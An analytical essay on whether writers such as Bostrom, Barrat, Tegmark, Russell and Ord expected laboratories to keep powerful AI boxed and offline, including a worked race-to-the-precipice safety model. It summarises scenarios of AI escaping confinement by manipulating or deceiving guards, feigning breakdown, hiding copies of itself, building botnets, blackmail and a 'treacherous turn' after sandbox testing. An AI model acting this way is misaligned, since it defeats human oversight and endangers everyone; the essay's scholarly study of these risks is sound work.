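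Bostrom says domesticity goes naturally with a box, because the makers can try to build an AI that is unable to escape and also doesn't want to (p. 141). The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), describes the classic example as an oracle that would be happy to answer questions from inside its box. Danaher worries that the AI's idea of having little effect on the world might not match ours.

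Bostrom says that independent safeguards should improve the odds, but in a note he compares stacking them to putting one leaky bucket inside another, since the water still comes out (p. 284). Both remarks can be right. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, both will fail only one time in a hundred. But a superintelligence clever enough to defeat the first is probably clever enough to defeat the second, in which case the second adds little. He therefore advises working on each safeguard as if it were the only one.

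### Does the AI in his scenarios start online?

In chapter 6, Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might take over the world. An early AI learns to improve itself and soon becomes far more intelligent than its programmers. It then plans in secret, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. An internet connection would be most useful during the secret stage, when the AI needs more computers and money.

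Bostrom writes that if a powerful AI's makers have confined it to an isolated computer, "perhaps for safety reasons", it may talk the gatekeepers into giving it an internet port or hack its way out (p. 96). The "if" and the "perhaps" suggest that he didn't assume laboratories would isolate their AI. His table of the skills that such an AI would need covers both cases, since hacking would let an AI take over computing power across the internet and would also let a boxed AI escape (p. 94).

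The chapter's most concrete story, which comes from Yudkowsky, is about an unboxed AI. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, then emails the DNA sequences for them to laboratories that make DNA to order. It uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone it finds online to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions, and the AI uses this to build better ones. Bostrom points out that this AI has internet access from the start, and that without that access the plan would need additional steps, such as convincing people to set the AI free (p. 98).

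He then predicts that a superintelligence "will presumably be born into a highly networked world", with cloud computing, drones, automated laboratories and electronic payments (p. 98). This prediction is about the world around the AI and doesn't cover whether the AI itself will have a connection. He doubts that the networking will make much difference in the end, because one pliable human helper would probably be enough (p. 99). This may be why he leaves the question of internet access open. If a superintelligence would get what it wanted with or without a connection, he has little need to predict whether laboratories will give it one.

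Chapter 10 compares types of AI, which differ in how far they could be boxed. All the usual boxing methods apply to an oracle. Bostrom suggests that an oracle could work from a fixed body of information, such as "a stored snapshot of the Internet" (p. 146). ChatGPT before plugins was somewhat similar, since it was offline but still had information about the world.

Bostrom calls an AI that carries out commands a genie, and it is harder to box because it needs some way to act. He asks what we would gain by giving a superintelligence direct control of machinery, when it could produce a blueprint for people to inspect and carry out themselves. He finds that the extra speed and convenience "seems hardly worth the loss" of the stronger boxing methods (p. 148). This passage probably supports the retort more than any other in the book. A reader could reasonably conclude from it that sensible developers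 would keep a person between the AI and the world. Companies have since put a much higher value on speed and convenience, at least for weaker systems. But Bostrom is judging what would be worth doing with a superintelligence, and he doesn't predict that developers will agree with him.

Bostrom concludes that it is not easy to say whether an oracle is safer than what he calls a sovereign, an AI that pursues broad goals in the world without waiting for orders (p. 158). An oracle gives great power to whoever asks the questions, and that person may be foolish or corrupt. Nobody could box a sovereign, but its makers might design it so that no one could misuse it. Bostrom would have had no reason to make this comparison if he had assumed that powerful AI would stay in a box.

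Others had suggested avoiding the problem by building a tool, an AI more like ordinary software, with no aims of its own. Bostrom replies that software with a powerful search for solutions may also start to plan how it searches. Its plan might begin with getting more computing power and removing the people who could interrupt it (p. 153). He doesn't explain how the tool would reach other computers. He says only that boxing may be possible, depending on how the tool is built (p. 157), so the danger he describes seems to involve a tool that is unboxed or poorly boxed.

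### The genie and the bottle

In 2015 Bostrom made the argument to a wider audience in Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*. The article discusses controlling what an AI can do, for example by denying it internet access. Bostrom grants that such limits could be useful in the early stages of building a superintelligence, but he says we can't expect to keep such a genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". It might, for example, trick its gatekeepers into letting it out. He advises shaping its goals instead.

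Bostrom's claim that a limit helps at first is in some tension with his claim that the bottle won't hold the genie even briefly. The most likely explanation is that the early stages come before the machine is superintelligent, which would fit what he wrote about stunting and tripwires. He uses "genie" here in its everyday sense, to cover any very powerful AI.

In this remark, Bostrom predicts that the bottle will fail. He was answering people who hoped to rely on a bottle, and his answer applies whether or not any laboratory uses one, so the image doesn't by itself show that he expected one to be used. He imagined the AI getting out by outwitting its keepers. In 2023 OpenAI deliberately connected a much weaker system to the internet, a possibility Bostrom doesn't address in the interview.

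Yudkowsky names none of the sceptics he remembers, but the reading group's post, *Superintelligence 13*, also quotes two people who thought Bostrom had made control sound too hard. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book mostly favourably, wanted more thought about pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The writer Kevin Kelly called control an engineering problem. He predicted that people will reprogram an AI if they don't like what it decides, and that there will be "tons of scrutiny". Both men expected people to be able to correct or stop an AI, but in the quoted passages neither says that anyone will keep it off the internet.

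Some of the book's readers may have expected more care from AI builders than Bostrom did. In the comments on the same post, a political scientist complained that many participants wrote "we" and "us" as though all AI engineers would behave in similar, benign ways. He thought this unrealistic because some AI builders would be less careful than others.

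## Did the other books expect AI to be kept offline?

Bostrom left open whether laboratories would isolate a powerful AI. Two other books from those years begin with a story in which the makers do isolate one, and these stories probably support the retort more than any argument in the literature does. In one story, a team takes its machine offline just before it becomes dangerous, and in the other, the machine has never been online. Someone who remembered the stories but forgot the rest of the books could easily believe that AI risk writers expected real laboratories to do the same.

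### The Busy Child

In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat imagines an AI that its makers call the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer and keeps rewriting its own program. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3% more intelligent. During development, its makers connect it to the internet, where it collects a vast store of human knowledge. Then, expecting its intelligence to shoot up, they disconnect it from the internet and every other network. In two days it becomes a thousand times more intelligent than any human. It tries to escape so that it can find resources to pursue its goals and its makers can't switch it off. A small group of them guards it, with one rule, never to connect its computer to any network. Barrat thinks they would lose. He imagines the AI winning over its guards, going online, hiding copies of itself in other people's computers and taking control of electricity,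 water and communications. It might then turn the whole planet, including people, into material it can use, without malice.

The makers in this story connect their AI to the internet and disconnect it only when they expect it to become superintelligent, so it is an odd story to cite for the claim that laboratories would never connect powerful AI. By the time they disconnect it, the AI has read an enormous amount. Barrat expects it to draw on the history of social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what they normally wouldn't, and to use this on its guards. Tegmark gave much the same reason in 2023 for not connecting AI to the internet at all.

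The makers would also find it hard to time their response. If each rewrite makes the AI 3% more intelligent, it needs about 234 rewrites to multiply its intelligence by a thousand. Doing that in two days takes one rewrite roughly every twelve minutes, and at that rate the AI goes from human level to ten times human level in about sixteen hours. The 3% is only an illustration, and a real AI might improve much more slowly or in jumps. But makers who waited until such a machine looked dangerous might have less than a day to act, and Barrat's makers lose even though they act beforehand.

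Barrat uses the confinement to argue that a box would not hold the AI. He asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by talking mice. You might offer them a recipe for cheese torte, then wealth, then very long lives. You might also warn them that the cats are building a superintelligence, and promise protection. Barrat's prisoner differs from its guards in kind as well as in speed, whereas Vinge's was only a human who thought fast.

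Other plans depend less on persuasion. The AI might pretend to have broken down, so that its makers reconnect it to a network or somebody's laptop to find out why. It might compress its own code and hide it inside a useful program it gives them. It can also make copies of itself and have them rehearse the escape hundreds of times. Barrat points out that the humans have to lose only once for the AI to escape. If each attempt had just a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time.

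That calculation overestimates the AI's chances, because a failed attempt may alarm the guards, and Barrat himself says the AI must avoid frightening them into unplugging it. He also compares facing a superintelligence to playing IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Two grandmasters said playing it was like having a wall come at them, and he thinks a superintelligence would be worse. The comparison is weak because a chess player has to move, whereas a guard can refuse every request. Barrat's argument would be stronger with Chalmers and Bostrom's point that a completely sealed machine is useless, which tempts its makers to loosen the restrictions.

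Two remarks in the chapter suggest that Barrat took the scene seriously as a picture of the future. He returns to the AI's drives and abilities to give a better sense of "what I'm afraid we'll soon be facing". After saying that a handful of people should never be in a position where their actions decide whether many others die, he adds, "that's precisely where we're headed". Someone could quote these lines as a forecast that a small team will guard a sealed machine.

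The reason he gives in the same sentence makes this reading less likely. He writes that many organisations in many countries are working towards human-level AI "with insufficient safeguards", which would be a strange complaint if he expected all of them to disconnect their machines and stick to an unbreakable rule. The reading is still barely possible, because he thinks even that safeguard would fail and might have called it insufficient too. But later in the chapter he names several developers, including Google, the company Cycorp and the American military research agency DARPA, without suggesting that any of them would keep a powerful AI offline.

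The makers in the story aren't especially careful either. While the AI was weak it seemed harmless, so they gave no thought to making it friendly, and they start to wonder about this when it may be too late. Barrat advises settling how a superintelligence would be disposed towards people before deciding whether to develop it. He doesn't advise anyone to build a better box. His chapter assumes a box, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

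### The Omega Team

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) begins with a longer story, most of which also appeared in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). A secretive group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, has built an AI called Prometheus that is unusually good at designing other AI systems. The Omegas keep it in a locked room with no internet connection and give it a stored copy of much of the web. They launch it one Friday morning, and by nightfall it has improved enough to earn them money on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Soon it is making animated films, which the Omegas sell through their own media company while hiding where the films come from. They spend the profits on new technology, which human engineers develop from reports Prometheus wrote. Then they launch and buy news channels, pay for schools and community projects, and groom politicians.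 In the end, an alliance of companies they control has taken over most of what governments used to do, and one small group runs the world without Prometheus ever breaking out.

Tegmark describes the confinement in more detail than Barrat does. Prometheus can only send messages and documents to a computer that the Omegas control. The programs it writes to earn money on Mechanical Turk are harder to contain, because they have to run on rented machines in Amazon's cloud. The Omegas don't fully understand these programs and fear that one might spread itself across the internet. So they run each one inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, which they nickname Pandora's Box. It has no keyboard, screen or network connection. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The Omegas then wipe the memory so the program can't learn from one job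 to the next.

These precautions cost the Omegas a great deal of money. They plan to sell computer games, which they expect to bring in $10 billion before long, but a security specialist on the team talks them out of it. A graphics-heavy game needs full access to the player's machine, so it can't run in Pandora's Box, and the Omegas can't be sure what else the code might do. Other software has the same drawback, so they give up a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They choose films and text because people can understand what these contain. Later they hire scientists and engineers rather than build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly. They can afford to be careful, because within three months the media company is making over $100 million a day.

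The box helps the plot by explaining why people with a superintelligence would start a film company. It also keeps Tegmark's Omegas in charge, so the danger comes from them. Barrat's guards lose control of their AI, but the Omegas use theirs to take over the world. Most of Prometheus's contribution passes through a narrow channel of documents, films and approved programs, which is enough for the takeover. The Omegas are in much the same position as Alice in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Prometheus may even have been steering them, since it wrote the growth plan they followed and nothing in the story rules this out.

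Even the Omegas, who have what Tegmark calls "breakout paranoia", eventually let Prometheus, their superintelligence, read the live internet, apparently because this is useful. In the version of the story Nautilus printed, within a year or so of the launch their news channels often break scandals first because Prometheus monitors the internet in real time. A stored copy of the web wouldn't allow this, so somebody must have given it a live feed, though Tegmark doesn't explain how the feed works. By then Prometheus also seems to run in data centres around the world, whose staff don't know what their machines are computing.

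The Omegas are also selective about which risks they worry about. They consider having Prometheus hack to get inside information they could trade on, but decide against it because it might attract attention. Tegmark doesn't mention the risk of a breakout here.

The story still supports the retort. Tegmark first mentions the missing internet connection in passing, as an ordinary measure taken "for security reasons". The Omegas also have a sensible reason to keep the AI offline, since they can't be sure how its goals will change as it improves itself. A reader in 2017 could reasonably have supposed that any competent laboratory would do the same.

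But Tegmark does not say that it would. The story's only hint about other developers is that the Omegas go ahead because they are convinced that otherwise "someone less idealistic would". Their chief executive picked them partly for their idealism, so they are a poor guide to what an average company would do, and they evidently thought so themselves. At the end of the magazine version, Tegmark asks whether anything remotely like the story could happen, and leaves the reader to answer.

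He is more definite about the Omegas' business plan. In a footnote, which also appears in the French edition, *La vie 3.0*, he explains that he set the story in the present-day economy for simplicity, although most researchers think such AI is at least several decades away. He adds that the project should go even better in the future if the digital economy keeps growing. So he considered how realistic the money-making was. The footnote is attached to the sentence about the stored copy of the web, where he could also have discussed what real laboratories would do about the internet, but he didn't.

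Elsewhere in the book, Tegmark seems to take it for granted that AI will act in the world. In his summary of chapter 3, he writes that when we allow AI to control real-world systems, it is crucial to make it more robust. His examples there are near-term ones, such as power grids and self-driving cars, so the passage isn't evidence of what he expected of superintelligence. Chapter 4 includes a section called "Prometheus Takes Over the World", and the title alone suggests a version of the story in which the box fails. In the prelude, he supposes that a careful team keeps a superintelligence under control, and asks what the team might do with it.

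### Russell's answer to the box

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) treats boxing as one of several easy ways out that people think of when they first grasp the risk, and he admits that he looked for one himself (p. 160). Others include switching the machine off and merging with it. He heads the passage with the end of a question, "put it in a box?" (p. 161).

The proposal is to build an oracle and keep it behind a kind of firewall. In the version Russell describes, the AI can have any level of intelligence, but it can only answer yes or no, or give a probability. It can consult everything that humans know through a read-only connection, but has no direct access to the internet (p. 161). This is stricter than OpenAI's first browsing plugin, because a true read-only connection would let no information out, while a program that fetches a web page has to send a request to somebody else's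 server, and the address it requests can carry a message.

People who built such an oracle would have to do without superintelligent robots and assistants. They could still ask it whether an infection causes Alzheimer's disease or whether banning autonomous weapons is a good idea. Russell thinks the answers would have enormous economic value.

He then explains why the box might not hold (p. 162). The oracle would study its surroundings as hard as we study ours, including its hardware and the mysterious beings who send it questions. Even if its only goal were to give accurate answers in a reasonable time, it would have a reason to get out. With more computers, it could get more answers right. It could also control the people who question it and make them ask only easy questions. If it gets 70% of hard questions right and 99% of easy ones, for example, changing the questions might help it more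 than any amount of thought. Russell notes that nobody has invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, let alone superintelligent machines.

The argument about goals is the most important of these because it applies even to an oracle with a seemingly harmless goal. If Russell is right, simply aiming to answer well could make the oracle try to escape. His remark about firewalls also casts doubt on Pandora's Box. Tegmark compares its rules to the laws of physics and says that the software inside can no more leave than we can travel faster than light. This would be true of a perfect virtual machine, but the people who write virtual machines make mistakes.

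Russell thinks some of these problems may have solutions. Builders could require the oracle to give only conclusions that its information supports, and could check mathematically that the program obeys this rule (p. 162). But part of the program still has to decide which of the countless possible calculations to do next. That part's job is to reach the strongest possible conclusion as quickly as it can, so it would benefit from having more hardware and from staying switched on. The program might therefore look for extra computers even if it proves only true theorems. Bostrom makes much the same objection to tool AI.

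None of this led Russell to reject boxing. In 2018 his research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, held a workshop on what people would do if they were certain that superintelligent AI would arrive within a decade. Russell answered that he would persuade developers to hold off on building a general-purpose agent, which chooses its own actions in the real world, and to build an oracle instead (p. 162). Researchers would meanwhile work on making oracles as safe as possible. He thought they would have a better chance of solving this problem in time, because controlling an oracle was almost certainly easier than controlling an agent (p. 163).

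This is clear advice to use a kind of box, at least for a while. Russell comes closest to a forecast when he explains why developers might follow it. A superintelligent oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, so developers "might be willing to accept this restriction" (p. 163). But if he had expected them to choose oracles, he wouldn't have needed to persuade them. The advice also answers a hypothetical question about a certainty that nobody had in 2018.

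Elsewhere, Russell plainly has connected AI in mind. An early example of harm in the book is the software that selects posts on social media, which isn't very intelligent but influences billions of people (p. 8). Just before the passage on boxes, he suggests that a superintelligence could protect itself with smart contracts, programs that run across so many computers that nobody can easily interrupt them (p. 161), and it would need some kind of network access to do that. He also thinks that if somebody handed us a highly intelligent machine and we had to control it, "we would be toast" (p. 171). He would rather design machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those are.

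Russell also quotes a sceptic who did expect people to be careful. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, he reports that the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thought it inappropriate to call attention to the risks of AI because the "culture of safety in ..." would eliminate all the serious ones. Russell replies that this culture also produced Chernobyl, and that a culture of safety works only when people point out what could go wrong.

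Here a named author, arguing against AI risk writers years before ChatGPT went online, forecast that society would handle AI safely. This is similar to what Yudkowsky remembers sceptics saying, but the words Russell quotes don't mention boxes or the internet, and Russell is summarising an opponent. Russell thought that perhaps the most common reply among AI researchers was a different one, that "we can always just switch it off". Someone who relies on an off switch may not see much need for a box. Russell answers that a superintelligence would have thought of being switched off and taken steps to prevent it.

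### The first step in Ord's takeover

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes how an AI might seize control, and in his account no one seals the AI in a room or guards it. In the excerpt Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), Ord writes that the AI could first gain access to the internet and hide thousands of copies of itself on poorly protected computers around the world. To destroy it, people would then have to erase every drive that might hold a copy, and he thinks political obstacles would make this practically impossible.

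Next it could take over millions of other computers without their owners' permission and link them into a botnet, which would give it much more computing power. It could empty the bank accounts it found on those machines, and use the money, blackmail or propaganda to get people to work for it. Ord compares the AI at this stage to a well-funded criminal underworld that is much harder to eliminate. From there it might develop new weapons, manipulate world leaders or improve its own intelligence. He points out that human criminals have already taken all the early steps using only the internet.

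Internet access matters more in Ord's account than in Bostrom's, where a single human helper could probably make up for the lack of it. An AI following Ord's path needs the internet to make backup copies of itself, take over computers and steal money, so keeping it offline would be a serious obstacle, at least until somebody connected it.

Ord writes that the AI "could gain" access, which suggests that it may start without any. He doesn't say why, and its makers might have isolated it deliberately or just not connected it yet. He also doesn't say whether the AI hacks its way out, persuades someone to help or is given a connection. At most, he assumes for this one story that the AI begins offline. He calls the story an illustration and a lower bound on what is possible, so even that assumption isn't a prediction about laboratories.

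Ord also argues that an AI would not need robots to take control, because words, pictures and sounds would be enough. His examples are Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who gained power by persuading millions of other people to fight for them. If he is right, a boxed AI with a text channel already has the kind of tool it needs to get connected to the internet. The comparison only partly supports this, because the dictators could address whole populations and needed only some people to follow them, while a boxed AI can address only its gatekeepers, who may have trained for the job.

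Ord doesn't discuss that case. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, an online post reproducing pages 137 to 149 of the book, contains a fuller version of his argument. There he considers building systems that always obey us, building systems whose goals match ours, and turning a system off if it goes wrong. He says that researchers are finding the first two far harder than they expected, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would probably resist the third. Boxing isn't among the safeguards he considers there. If AI risk writers had generally expected laboratories to box AI, it would have been natural for him to explain here why that wouldn't keep us safe. He also expects some developers to give very little attention to ethical constraints.

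### The eight books

The table lists four more books as not checked: Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014), Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015), Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) and Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). These books may still discuss the subject. Armstrong and Yampolskiy both published papers on confining AI in 2012, so their books probably contain advice about boxes, and perhaps a forecast. For the other four books, the table cites the part of the book that supports each answer.

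| Book | Does a story show a boxed AI? | Does the author advise boxing? | Does the author forecast boxing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention*, 2013 | Yes. The makers of the Busy Child connect it, then disconnect it | Not in chapter 1, where he advises settling its attitude to people first | Not in chapter 1, where he complains of "insufficient safeguards" |
| Armstrong, *Smarter Than Us*, 2014 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
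| Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity*, 2015 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Yampolskiy, *Artificial Superintelligence*, 2015 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0*, 2017 | Yes. The Omegas keep Prometheus offline, though it later monitors the internet | Not in the prelude; chapter 4 not checked | Not in the prelude; chapter 4 not checked |
| Chivers, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, 2019 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
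| Russell, *Human Compatible*, 2019 | Not in the passage on boxing (pp. 161–163) | Yes, if superintelligence is near: build an oracle first | Not in that passage, where he hopes to persuade developers |
| Ord, *The Precipice*, 2020 | No. In the takeover story, the AI gains internet access as its first step | Not in his argument about AI takeover | Not in his argument about AI takeover |

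## Did the books warn that competition would erode such measures?

Bostrom expected haste and competition to weaken safety precautions, and he explained how this could happen in more detail than the other authors. This is relevant to the retort because someone who expects developers to cut corners can't easily be confident that all of them will keep their AI offline. But the warnings are mostly about precautions in general, and none mentions a company connecting its AI to the internet to make money.

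*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about haste. Some sparrows decide that an owl could help them build nests and watch for the cat. One asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there, and the flock flies off to look for one. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have an answer. The sparrows have no rivals for the egg and hurry only because they want the owl.

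### The treacherous turn

In chapter 8, Bostrom grants that it "might seem incredible" that a project would release an AI without good reason to trust it, or that society would let this happen (p. 116). He replies that there are "many hazards" along the way, and his first example is the plan to release an AI once it has behaved well in a sandbox. He says we shouldn't be too confident that every serious project would notice the flaw in this plan, however obvious it may seem (p. 117).

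He then tells a story about how it could happen (pp. 117–118). Over some decades AI improves, and people use it to run trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Now and then a driverless truck crashes or a drone fires on civilians, and investigators find that the AI misjudged the situation. Some people call for regulation and others for smarter systems, while a few predict catastrophe. The industry's momentum keeps development going, and the smarter systems have fewer accidents. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Then some researchers make progress towards general machine intelligence. In a sandbox, they carefully test an early version that can improve itself. It behaves well, and confidence in it grows as they make it more intelligent.

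In Bostrom's scenario, anyone who still objects has a hard time (p. 118). Earlier alarmists have repeatedly been wrong, and smarter machines have had better accident records. Large industries have a stake in AI, which many people consider vital to the economy and to military power. The researchers are excited, and after most of a century of work on the problem they won't stop just as it is about to succeed. The developers have also performed some "safety rituals", which make them look responsible without slowing them down much. The sandbox results are as good as they could be, and the project goes ahead. But the AI had cooperated only while it was weak, and once it is strong enough it turns on its makers. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn (p. 119).

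The researchers in this story keep their most advanced AI in a sandbox and test it carefully, which a supporter of the retort could quote. But they let it out once it passes their tests, so it doesn't need to break out or find a gullible gatekeeper. This is the opposite of predicting that laboratories would never connect a powerful AI to the outside world.

The story also treats weaker systems differently from the most advanced one. AI that drives trucks and flies drones is already in use, for profit or in war, while the researchers still keep theirs in a sandbox. ChatGPT in 2023 was a commercial product and far from a superintelligence, so it has more in common with the AI in the trucks. Read as a forecast, the story suggests that companies would deploy such a system.

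Bostrom asks the reader to "consider" this scenario and says what "we may suppose" about it. He needs it to be believable, because he is answering people who find a reckless release incredible, but he doesn't say that it will probably happen. The scenario therefore doesn't show that he thought either the sandbox or the release was the most likely outcome.

The retort partly resembles one of the difficulties Bostrom lists, that of alarmists whose predictions keep failing. But his alarmists are wrong about how much harm machines will do, whereas the retort accuses AI risk writers of being wrong about how laboratories would behave. Having foreseen the complaint also doesn't answer it, because people who are repeatedly wrong do deserve less trust. Bostrom argues only that a good record with weak machines tells us little about strong ones.

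Some readers will know the story only from *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an online excerpt that leaves out the book's safety rituals and adds a sentence in which the researchers let the AI out of its sandbox. The release is therefore more explicit than in the book, but the developers seem more conscientious, because the missing rituals suggested that some of their precautions were for show.

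### Projects in a hurry

Bostrom's plainest remark about cutting corners is in chapter 9, where he writes that projects "may skimp on procedural safeguards" if money is tight or they think they are in a close race that only one can win (p. 128). The safeguards he has just listed are background checks on key staff, careful control over changes to the software, and independent auditors, rather than boxes for the AI. They are meant to protect a project's sponsor from scientists and programmers on the project who might sabotage the work. He says these measures cost money and can slow progress by discouraging creative and independent thought.

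The same reasoning applies to a box, which also costs money and slows people down. But Bostrom doesn't make that connection in the passage, so citing it as a warning that laboratories would stop confining their AI would overstate what he wrote.

He is more direct about tripwires, the tests that shut an AI down when they detect danger. If managers who are "impatient to make progress" just switch the system back on, he writes, they have gained no safety, even if the tripwire worked perfectly (p. 138). The same is true if they make some token change so that the alarm won't go off next time. Bostrom is warning that people might defeat the measure themselves out of impatience. He doesn't predict that managers will do this, but he evidently doesn't take their good conduct for granted.

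In chapter 15, Bostrom imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype AI. With a little more work it might become "useful and profitable" (p. 258). Then somebody discovers that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. The project could abandon its design, or it could find reasons to doubt the discovery. Bostrom would much prefer developers who reliably abandon the design, but he says it is not easy to build institutions that will destroy their own work because of an uncertain argument. This is one of the few places where he mentions profit as a reason to continue with an unsafe system. He doesn't say what the product is or whether it would be online.

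People may also hurry for reasons other than money. Bostrom quotes a blog commenter who wants faster progress so that he will live to see the results (p. 245). Bostrom finds this reasonable from a selfish point of view. Almost everyone now living will otherwise die within a century, and a superintelligence that turned out well could probably extend their lives indefinitely. Someone who cares mainly about living people therefore has a reason to accept risks that would look foolish to someone who also cares about future generations.

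By the last pages, Bostrom sounds close to despair. He compares humanity to children playing with a bomb, each with a separate trigger, and sees hardly any chance that all of them will put it down. He writes that "some little idiot is bound to" set it off out of curiosity (p. 259). He words this as a forecast, so it would be odd if he expected every laboratory to keep its machine safely locked up.

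### A model of the race

Bostrom discusses competition mainly in Chapter 14. He writes that a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another (p. 246), even if no other project exists. The Allies built the atomic bomb as quickly as they did partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. Bostrom thinks the development of superintelligence will likely involve at least a mild race, and possibly a severe one. He says such a race could make projects move faster and invest less in controlling what they build.

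This discussion draws on a small mathematical model published the year before in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Armstrong and Bostrom had also worked on the 2012 study of how to confine an oracle. In the 2013 paper, they and Shulman considered whether developers in a race would bother with precautions at all.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ. Each team also chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

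A disaster is worth 0 to every team, whoever causes it. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. The race then goes as follows:

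1. Both teams start with complete safety. Each wins half the time, so each can expect a payoff of 0.5.
2. One team considers lowering its safety by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by about 0.01, and winning is worth 1, so it would gain about 0.01.
3. The cut would also add a 0.01 risk of disaster. This costs the team something only if it wins, which happens half the time, so it would lose about 0.005. Cutting is worthwhile.
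4. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting. As they do, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster.
5. When safety reaches 0.5, a further cut of 0.01 would gain a team about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and cost it about 0.005. Neither team has a reason to go on cutting.

The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. Both teams would have been better off keeping all their precautions, but neither could rely on the other to do so.

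For n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the general result is

s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en),

as long as µ is less than en. If µ is larger, every team chooses complete safety. With five teams instead of two, and µ and e still 1, the risk rises to 80%. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before. But the team now wins only one time in five, so it less often suffers for the extra risk.

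The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1. The figures for teams that know only their own capability are calculated from the safety levels Armstrong and colleagues derive, because their printed formula for the total risk in that case contains an error.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
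| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case. More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If every team's capability is public and enmity (e) is 1, the strongest team can take only as much precaution as its lead over the next team. With any more, the next team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. With two teams, that lead averages a third, so the average risk is two thirds.

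Bostrom slightly overstates these results in his book, where he writes that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario and that each increase in information makes the race worse (p. 248). The paper contains exceptions to both claims. The table shows that when e is 0.5, two teams are safer if they know everything than if each knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and differences in capability matter a lot. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

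These percentages are not estimates of real danger. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful and that carelessness can lead to disaster, and they choose the scales for convenience. They acknowledge that a better model might give teams uncertain information about one another, vary the enmity between them, or let the race develop over time. They also assume that precautions always put a team at a competitive disadvantage. Real precautions sometimes help a developer, for example when customers want a product they can trust, and a team would have no competitive reason to drop those.

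For the retort, the model's most important limitation is that teams earn nothing until the race is over, when the winner gets what the paper calls a "successful and profitable" AI. A company that connects a chatbot to the internet is selling an intermediate product, which may also pay for the next one. The model therefore leaves out the commercial pressure that would have been most relevant in 2023. It also represents all precautions by one number, so we can't use it to predict whether a team under pressure would give up its box before its auditors or its tripwires.

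The model does explain how responsible people could end up taking risks that none of them wanted. Nobody in it is reckless or stupid, and every team would prefer a safe race. This is a better reason to expect weak precautions than Bostrom's remark about the little idiot, because it applies even if everyone is sensible.

Bostrom's remedy is for the competitors to cooperate. He suggests that firms could merge or invest in each other, so that each has less to lose if another wins. They could also adopt a "windfall clause", a promise to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year (p. 254). Making this promise should cost a firm almost nothing, because it is so unlikely to earn that much. Bostrom had clearly considered that a private company might build the first superintelligence.

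He also discusses an international project run by governments, whose scientists might have to live apart from the rest of the world and communicate with it through a single carefully vetted channel (p. 253). He thinks this level of security might be nearly unattainable at present. If he doubted that governments could isolate a group of scientists, he probably did not assume that competing companies would isolate their machines.

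### What the others say about profit and rivalry

Katja Grace, who ran the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, applied the argument about competition to boxes. She wrote in *Superintelligence 13* that an unconstrained AI will overtake a controlled one "as soon as someone else isn't so careful", which assumes that not everyone will use a box. She doesn't say who will be careless or why, but her assumption is almost the opposite of the belief attributed to AI risk writers in the retort. She compared boxes, stunting and tripwires to slowing down AI research, which gives people time to find better solutions but isn't a solution itself.

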